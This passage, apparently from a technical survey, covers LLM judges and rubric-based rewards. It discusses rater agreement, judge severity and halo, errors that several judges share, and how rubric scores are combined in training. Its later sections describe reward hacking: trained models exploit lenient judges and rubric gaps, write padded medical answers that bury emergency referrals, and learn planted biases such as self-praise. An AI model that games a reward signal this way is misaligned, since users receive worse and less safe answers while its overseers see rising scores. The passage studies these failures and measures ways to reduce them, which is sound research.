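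*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate how harmful prompts were on a four-point scale, then merged the four levels into two because the raters often chose different levels. Even then, agreement between raters was only 0.55 (kappa), and the new labels contradicted the original dataset's safe-or-unsafe labels for 27.5% of prompts. The prompts were deliberately hard ones that an automated safety filter had misclassified.

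Raters agreed less on yes-or-no labels than on grades in *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people. Four raters graded prompts, and their agreement was 0.63 for harmfulness and 0.43 to 0.56 for severity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for grades. When raters labelled models' responses as harmful or safe, the average kappa was 0.31. The yes-or-no format needn't be the cause of the lower agreement, because responses may be harder to judge than prompts.

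The same raters ranked categories of harm almost identically, even though their median grades ranged from 2 to 4. If they had all applied the same cut-off to their own grades, this difference in strictness could have produced opposite verdicts. With a yes-or-no question, each rater chooses a cut-off privately, and nobody can correct for it afterwards.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring formats for an LLM judge, GPT-4o, on 800 replies to people who had written about suicide, self-harm or despair. In one format, the judge gave each reply a single grade from 0 to 5. In another, its score was the sum of its verdicts on five criteria, such as whether the reply checked for a risk of suicide. The single grade had a correlation of 0.27 with experts' scores, and the sum had a correlation of 0.15. Adding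 examples of experts' reasoning to the five-criterion method raised its correlation to 0.48. On this safety task, splitting the grade into criteria helped only when the judge also had examples of how experts applied them.

### Finer scales for LLM judges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on every scale. The table gives the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) between the average human score and the average LLM score. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, so it falls if the two groups order items differently or if one group is consistently stricter.

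| Benchmark | Subject | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MoralChoice | Moral judgments | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| All six | | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

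Agreement between LLMs and people was lowest overall on the middle scale, so it doesn't fall steadily as the scale gets longer. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is smaller than the sampling error expected with 150 items. Agreement depends far more on the task than on the scale. On toxic language, the clearest safety task of the six, LLMs matched people well on all three scales.

The experiment tests the range of numbers more than the number of levels, because raters could use fractions. A rater who gives half points on a 0–5 scale has eleven levels to choose from, the same as one who gives whole points on a 0–10 scale. The experiment also did not include a yes-or-no format.

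### What reliability coefficients measure

ICC can be low even when errors are small. On the 0–5 scale, average human and LLM scores differed by 8.5% of the scale for MT-Bench and 13.0% for ToxiGen, yet MT-Bench has a much lower ICC. Its answers received more similar scores, so even small errors obscured the differences between them.

Pooling items from different tasks raises measured reliability, because it adds large differences between items. On the 0–5 scale, the LLM panel had a reliability of 0.94 over all 150 items but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on SummEval. Li and colleagues call this a reliability illusion.

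Some coefficients can't isolate the judge's performance. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for ten required elements each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common coefficient that measures how consistently the elements rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a flawless judge would have scored almost the same.

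For K criteria whose verdicts have an average correlation of r, KR-20 is approximately

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

In Zhu's data the average correlation between criteria, r, was 0.098, which gives a reliability of 0.52 for ten criteria. Twenty criteria with the same average correlation would give 0.68, so a developer could make a rubric look more reliable by lengthening it, without improving the judge. Reliability also depends on how much the chosen answers vary in quality. In Zhu's simulations, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge that erred on 4.7% of verdicts.

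Kappa has a related weakness in that it tends to be low when one label dominates, even if raters usually agree. If two raters each called 90% of replies harmful at random, they would agree 82% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), experts labelled 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. An LLM's severity grades, reduced to the same two labels, matched the experts' labels 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

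Zhu recommends checking the judge against known answers and reporting its rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of missing elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. A safety team can act on these rates because they show that the judge accepts too much. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the team would also know which lines to rewrite first.

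### Scores that contradict comparisons

Testers can find some of a judge's errors without knowing the correct judgments by having it evaluate the same answers in two ways. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges grade answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The questions came from two general chatbot benchmarks, not from safety tests. A pair counts as a conflict if the judge prefers the answer with the lower grade, declares a tie between answers with different grades, or prefers one of two answers with equal grades.

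Wang and colleagues also looked for contradictions among the comparisons. Some are cycles, where A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. Others involve ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. The table gives the rates before and after their remedy.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, before | After | Groups of five with a contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
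| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The remedy for grades is to average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and gives another a 4 with 60% and a 3 with 40%. Normally both answers would get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues take such averages on a 100-point scale and convert them back to the original one. For comparisons, they show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, add up the probabilities, and choose the most likely result.

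Wang and colleagues also found that conflicts became rarer as the scale grew from 5 to 100 points. However, their definition of a conflict inflates the rate on coarse scales. If all five grades are equally common and pairs are random, a fifth of pairs have equal grades. A judge that never declares a tie in comparisons would then have a conflict rate of at least 20%, even if all its grades and comparisons were right. On a 100-point scale the minimum would be 1%. The drop in conflicts is therefore evidence that judges can detect differences that coarse grades hide, not that they make fewer mistakes on fine scales. Averaging on the five-point scale alone lowered Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate to 17.1%, so the remedy doesn't depend entirely on extra levels.

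### Close pairs

Brocai and Becker (September 2026) argued in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such inconsistency mostly affects pairs that matter little for a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is better by Δ wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 55% for Δ = 0.2 and 95% for Δ = 3. A judge that reverses itself on a pair with Δ = 0.2 is behaving as the model predicts, and repeated comparisons average such reversals out. A reversal on a pair with Δ = 3 is strong evidence of an error, but the usual measures of consistency give both kinds of reversal the same weight.

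Brocai and Becker tested six small LLMs as judges. The LLMs compared 200 school texts for readability and also judged 200 student essays. The rate of full cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rounded to zero for every judge. Nearly all the contradictions involved ties, and such contradictions can be reasonable. A judge that notices only large differences may call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but still prefer A to C.

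One judge, Gemma-3-4B, kept its choice on only 22% of readability pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Their final rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the most unequal pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs.

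The argument is weaker for safety decisions. A developer choosing between two successive versions of the health assistant may be making just one close comparison. An acceptance threshold also separates answers of nearly equal quality, and reversing their order changes which ones pass. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when developers compare models of similar ability.

### Severity and halo

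A judge can be consistent and still be too strict. Monotonicity testing wouldn't reveal this, because subtracting the same amount from every grade leaves their order unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) audited 12 LLM judges using methods developed for human examiners and preregistered hypotheses and analyses. The judges scored 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, which is graded on five criteria for a total of 1,000 points. The rest were in English.

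On average, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference and the strictest scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a developer who picks a judge by correlation can't see how strict it is.

A judge's severity matters when a threshold decides which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, one inexpensive judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human reference. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to correct the judge's average by a constant. Wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, because a constant correction doesn't remove disagreement about individual essays. Model updates can also change severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points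 lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next.

Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation in a judge's scores but doesn't remove its bias. Nine of the twelve judges gave a stable score with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained human.

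Judgments on several criteria are also prone to *halo*, where one overall impression affects every score. A reader who admires an essay's argument may also overrate its grammar. But good writers tend to do several things well, so correlated scores aren't proof of halo. Sunkavalli therefore removed the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, and measured the correlations that remained. These averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

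Six of the judges then scored each criterion in a separate call, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports judging criteria separately, as rubric software like Autorubric does. The drop doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate, because random errors in individual scores would also lower the correlations.

Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether LLM judges show more halo than people. The registered comparison suggested that they do, with 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays, while the people had scored English ones on different criteria. When Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19 and the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was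 0.37 and the human raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. The same human scores had given halo figures between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier calculation, but the later one estimated essay quality from people and LLMs together. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

Vector-valued reward models usually compute all their scores from one reading of the answer, so they can't use separate calls in the same way. An audit of ArmoRM, the model with nineteen named scores, found that 25 of the 171 pairs of scores had correlations above 0.7 across 1,600 answers. The scores fell into roughly five groups.

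Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, possibly because of the human ratings that such models learn from. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the same correlation between the two qualities in HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings. If human raters hardly separate two qualities, a model that reproduces their ratings won't separate them either.

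The audit also tested whether each score could predict, with at least 65% accuracy, which of two answers people preferred. On 800 pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic, only 1 of the 19 scores passed. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs isolate particular abilities, 17 passed. The Anthropic dataset mixes pairs in which people chose the more helpful answer with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. In a pair judged on harmlessness, a correct helpfulness score could easily favour the answer people rejected.

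For a fairer test, the audit selected pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on the others. The verbosity score was higher for the wordier answer in 95% of the pairs chosen to differ in verbosity, although it had predicted people's overall preference in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs. The helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer in 67% of the pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness. Several other scores did slightly better on those pairs (71% or 72%), but with only about 200 of them, these differences are within sampling error.

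Scores that usually rise and fall together can still measure different qualities, but developers can find out whether they do only from test cases that are high in one quality and low in another.

### Shared perceptions, different weights

LLM judges from different companies often agree on how two answers differ even when they disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, mostly from general assistant and preference data. The judges chose an overall winner and compared the answers on 87 attributes, each in a separate call. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

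These figures leave out comparisons where either judge was undecided or changed its choice when the order was swapped, which probably raises them. Even so, some disagreement must come from how judges weigh the attributes. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 clear attribute comparisons in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

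When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels and left the attribute comparisons unchanged, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This is a reason for safety teams to collect separate scores and choose the weights openly.

### Errors that judges share

Agreement among judges is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether they do, using 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. Two of their nine test panels use yes-or-no criteria, one from HealthBench and one from chemistry coursework. The other seven mostly use grades and cover learner essays, dialogues and assistant replies.

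They compared three LLM judges with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On all seven graded panels, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and so did the Decider and the LLM judges, although such different designs might be expected to make different mistakes. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the LLM judges had an average agreement of 0.66 with one another and an agreement of 0.31 with the labels, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

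Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each graded panel, 84 in total. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of them (96.0%). The researchers estimated that independent errors would produce a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct grade. For the Decider's most confident errors, the judges repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an estimated 47.9% if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

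Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. However, the LLM judges also repeated errors on cases where every rater agreed.

The judges matched between 70% and 81% of the labels on the two yes-or-no panels, and between 13% and 72% on the graded ones. An exact match is harder with more levels, so this difference doesn't mean that grades are less reliable. Suppose the correct grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and a judge is right 60% of the time and otherwise off by one level, equally often up or down where both are possible. If grades of 3 or more count as safe, only confusions between 2 and 3 change the verdict, so the judge's verdict is right 92% of the time.

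Accuracy can also be a poor measure of a judge's performance. On HelpSteer2, a constant guess matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the three LLM judges did. For the learner essays, nearly half the average human ratings fell exactly between two grades, so the correct grade depended on a rounding rule. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore compare panels by weighted kappa, or by the gap between judges and human raters.

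Shared errors are a bigger problem for panels of judges than for long rubrics. The union bound still holds when errors are correlated, but majority voting relies on judges failing on different cases. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent and in 10% when they always fail together. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the median verdict of several judges never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

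## Experiments in training: how rubric scores are combined

During training, a model can learn to exploit flaws in the judge's verdicts, the list of criteria, or the rule that combines the verdicts into one reward.

### From ten verdicts to one reward

The usual reward extends the weighted rubric score, in which each verdict g is 1 or 0, by giving a negative weight to behaviour the answer should avoid:

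reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (sum of the positive weights).

A negative result counts as 0.

Suppose someone with chest pain writes to the health assistant. The rubric gives clear referral a weight of 10 and each of the other nine criteria a weight of 7, so the positive weights add up to 73. A long answer that never sends the user to hospital but meets the other nine criteria gets 63/73, or about 0.86. A short answer that opens with a clear referral and meets five of the other criteria gets 45/73, or about 0.62. If the long answer also recommends a needless test, and the rubric deducts 7 for that, its reward drops to about 0.77, still well above the short answer's.

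A common training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In this example, it would reinforce the answer without the referral.

Some developers instead credit an answer for each penalty it avoids and add the size of every penalty to the denominator. Scores from the two formulas aren't comparable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the same untrained model scores 0.21 on HealthBench with the first formula and 0.47 with the second.

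### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured how training on a weighted sum of rubric scores affects a model's medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, and it resembles the training reward. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

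Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 training steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that question.

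The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the reward.

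### Length, judges and weights

To find the cause, the researchers retrained the model with one change at a time. Each row for a trained model shows the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
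| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, judged in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

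Cutting the average length by 42% raised appropriateness by only about a point. Length may still be a factor, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and much more appropriate, so length can't explain the difference between the rewards. It may explain part of the gap between the trained models and the untrained one.

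Raising the weights of critical criteria didn't help. A *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage.

All three judges scored the trained model lower than the untrained one, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the judge. The score fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures in the table, and by 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8, with a judge from the same family as the training judge. With GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared medical answers without any rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide, respectively.

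One of the best results came from a simpler method, training the model to imitate sample answers published with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, although it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. Each sample answer was the best of six by rubric score, so choosing answers by rubric score does not necessarily do damage. The damage seems to come from optimising that score over hundreds of steps.

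### Grouping criteria

ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An LLM rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains. During training, the judge gives each group a single verdict, and a group that passes earns the total weight of its criteria.

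In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which ProRubric sorts into emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and communication (20). An answer that misses one emergency criterion of weight 10 and meets all the others gets 223/233, or 0.96, from a weighted sum. If the judge applies the groups correctly, the same answer loses all 59 emergency points and gets 174/233, or 0.75.

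Grouping changes how much each improvement raises the model's expected reward. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion more often raises it in proportion to the criterion's weight. Under grouping, the increase is proportional to the group's weight times the chance that the model meets every other criterion in the group. For example, four criteria with weight 1 each form a group with weight 4. If the model meets each of the other three half the time, independently, improving on the fourth raises the expected reward half as much as under a weighted sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the increase is nearly three times as large as under a weighted sum.

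Judging the criteria in groups, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method recovered slightly more, but still left the model 17 points below where it started. Strict conjunction doesn't seem to be essential, since partial credit for each group and a single overall score worked about as well. None of these versions rewards a criterion on its own.

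The paper attributes the remaining loss to summing across groups, because an answer that fails the emergency group can still make up for it with points from the other three. The single-group version casts doubt on this explanation, because it has no other groups to compensate, yet its appropriateness was no higher. That version learned less, since in about two thirds of cases all the answers to a question got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. But learning less should have kept it closer to the untrained model, which was more appropriate. Other possible causes are judge errors and omissions from the rubric.

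Grouping worked best with a KL penalty. With the strong penalty, ProRubric matched the weighted sum's coverage of 28.4 and scored higher on appropriateness, 53.6 compared with 49.3. Its appropriateness was almost as high as the untrained model's, and its coverage was slightly higher.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained separate models for three other domains and scored them on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The table gives the change in appropriateness compared with the untrained model.

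| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved while the other three domains declined. Part of this pattern fits the incentives that the researchers measured before training. Naming an item without analysing it earned far more reward in medicine than in dialogue or writing, and none in science, where criteria often require a derivation. But adding correct, unrequested material earned a reward in all four domains, and the paper doesn't explain why writing improved anyway. The rubrics also differed, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

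The science result depends on how one weighs completeness against focus, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in nearly every pair it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 90%. Grouping scored lower on a benchmark of questions that call for a full survey of the literature, with 61.1 for ProRubric and 62.9 for the weighted sum.

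### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can raise its rubric score without improving, either because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) separates these causes. It looks for judge errors by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger LLMs that applied the same rubric to the same answers, and for gaps in the rubric by comparing judges using the rubric with judges working without it.

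They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

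The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly grants 40 new credits in every period. If the model also earns 60 genuine credits, the rate is 40%, but if it earns only 20, the rate is 67%. Under the weak judge, however, the answers did get worse after step 200. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by that step, then fell to 0.28 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept improving. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score ended at 0.32. Each setting had only one training run, but two larger models showed a similar rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

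Developers who can't run a panel may be able to detect this stage from the model's own probabilities. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

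A strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. In medicine, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content.

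This evidence is a correlation, and the paper suggests testing it by changing the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test, which added one criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as it rose with grouping, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The added criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure, so the improvement is unsurprising, but developers can still use it. Missing criteria and compensatory aggregation both seem to contribute to the collapse, and fixing only one reverses only part of it.

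### One verdict for several criteria

Grouping prevents compensation within a group by making each verdict depend on several requirements, but judges often get such verdicts wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 wrongly granted credits. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. The 36.0% is a share of all wrong credits, not an error rate for compound criteria. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many such criteria the judges checked. The shares were almost the same for both training judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

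Grouping can still help when the judge is quite lenient. Suppose a group has eight criteria of equal weight and an answer misses only the referral. Under a weighted sum with perfect verdicts, the omission lowers the score by 12.5% of the group's weight. Now suppose the judge gives the whole group one verdict, passes 95% of complete answers, and wrongly passes 80% of answers that miss the referral. The omission then lowers the score by more, an average of 15% of the group's weight. This advantage disappears if the judge passes more than 82.5% of the incomplete answers, and a model in training may learn to write incomplete answers that pass.

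An experiment could weigh the two effects by training on the same criteria with three rewards:

- a weighted sum of separate verdicts,
- separate verdicts that a program combines, so that a group passes only if every criterion in it does,
- one verdict from the judge for each group.

Each of the three rewards would need at least three runs with a weak training judge and three with a strong one, for a minimum of 18 runs. Physicians would score the final answers and check a sample of the groups that passed. If compensation is the main problem, both kinds of grouping should beat the weighted sum with either judge. If leniency towards incomplete groups is the main problem, the single verdict should lose its advantage with the weak judge, while the program's version should keep more of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested only the single verdict, with one training judge.

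Combining the verdicts by program can compound the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails each criterion 5% of the time, independently, a group of eight criteria that are all met would pass only 66% of the time. A related experiment suggests that this brittleness matters. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects criteria that depend on one another. For example, an answer earns less for using evidence if its facts are wrong. When a strict rule removed all credit for a criterion whose prerequisite failed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6 on 500 HealthBench questions, compared with 56.7 for a weighted sum and 62.9 for a softer rule.

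The softer rule uses probabilities. If the judge gives a criterion probability p, and its only prerequisite holds with probability q, the criterion counts as

p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where λ is 0.6 for a weak dependence and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose the health assistant's list of warning symptoms has p = 0.9 and depends strongly on a clear referral, for which q = 0.25. The list then counts as 0.36, where the strict rule would give it nothing if the judge failed the referral. The softer rule keeps some credit when the judge may be wrong about the prerequisite. However, HealthBench scores are themselves rubric scores, so this experiment doesn't reveal whether appropriateness also improved.

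### Rule-based checks and essential criteria

Developers can also use a program instead of the judge to check some criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model that answers questions about images. For criteria with a checkable value, such as a time or a position, an LLM extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge scores the remaining criteria. For the health assistant, a program could check the emergency number in the same way.

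Their *hierarchical aggregation* divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more earn only partial credit. Otherwise it is a weighted sum. If referral is essential, the long answer from the chest pain example gets 0 instead of 0.86.

Across 15 benchmarks, the method raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards based on the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary weighted sum or report the effect of the essential criteria separately, so these gains don't show that the gate works.

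When tested separately, the program's checks made almost no difference on normal answers. Verdicts were correct 95.0% of the time with the checks and 95.3% without them. The checks reduced false credit from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers written to fool the scoring model, and from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never stated a final choice. Normal answers are therefore a poor test of a training judge, because a model in training may come to produce the unusual answers that the judge gets wrong.

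### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model begins to exploit its judge, or which flaw it has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant a flaw. They add 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and also record the score without this bonus. If the total keeps rising while the score without the bonus stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the flaw.

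The experiments tested four features on two sets of tasks, and Qwen3-4B learned to exploit six of the eight combinations. On health questions, it began using blessing phrases at about step 68 and certain favoured words at about step 91, but self-praise only at about step 460. It tended to start using a feature sooner if that feature already occurred in good answers.

| Training on health questions | HealthBench score |
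|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.8 |
| No planted flaw | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The flaw that the model found last did the most damage, so a trial run of 300 steps would have missed it.

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without seeing the separate score. Over the six runs, its best version was off by 20 steps on average. These tools only diagnose the problem. Researchers could also use the method to study grouping, by making a judge pass incomplete groups at different known rates to find the rate at which grouping stops helping.

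### A separate limit on harm

Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the average harm of a model's answers, as in a constrained decision process. One model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. In practice, the reward is the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score, and λ rises while the average harm score exceeds the limit. The reward is a weighted sum at any moment, but extra helpfulness can't permanently offset too much harm.

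The limit applies to an average, so many harmless answers can still offset a few dangerous ones, whereas conjunctive grouping acts on each answer. A single harm score can also hide a high level of one kind of harm behind low levels of others.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) lists three successors from 2024 that also treat safety as a constraint: SACPO, RePO and Constrained DPO. Chen, As and Krause object that such methods require retraining and don't let developers correct a model after deployment.

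### A safe region learned from one-bit labels

Their own method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and acts while it writes. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. SaP turns these numbers into features and learns a region that counts as safe. A vector of features f lies in the region if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

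where each φₖ is a set of weights and each ξₖ a threshold. Each inequality is a half-space, so the region has up to K flat sides, or *facets*.

The training examples are labelled only safe or unsafe. SaP learns to place safe examples inside every facet and each unsafe example outside at least one. This makes the rule conjunctive, although the labels don't specify the separate requirements. Some facets came to correspond to recognisable kinds of harm. One responded mainly to words about bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping.

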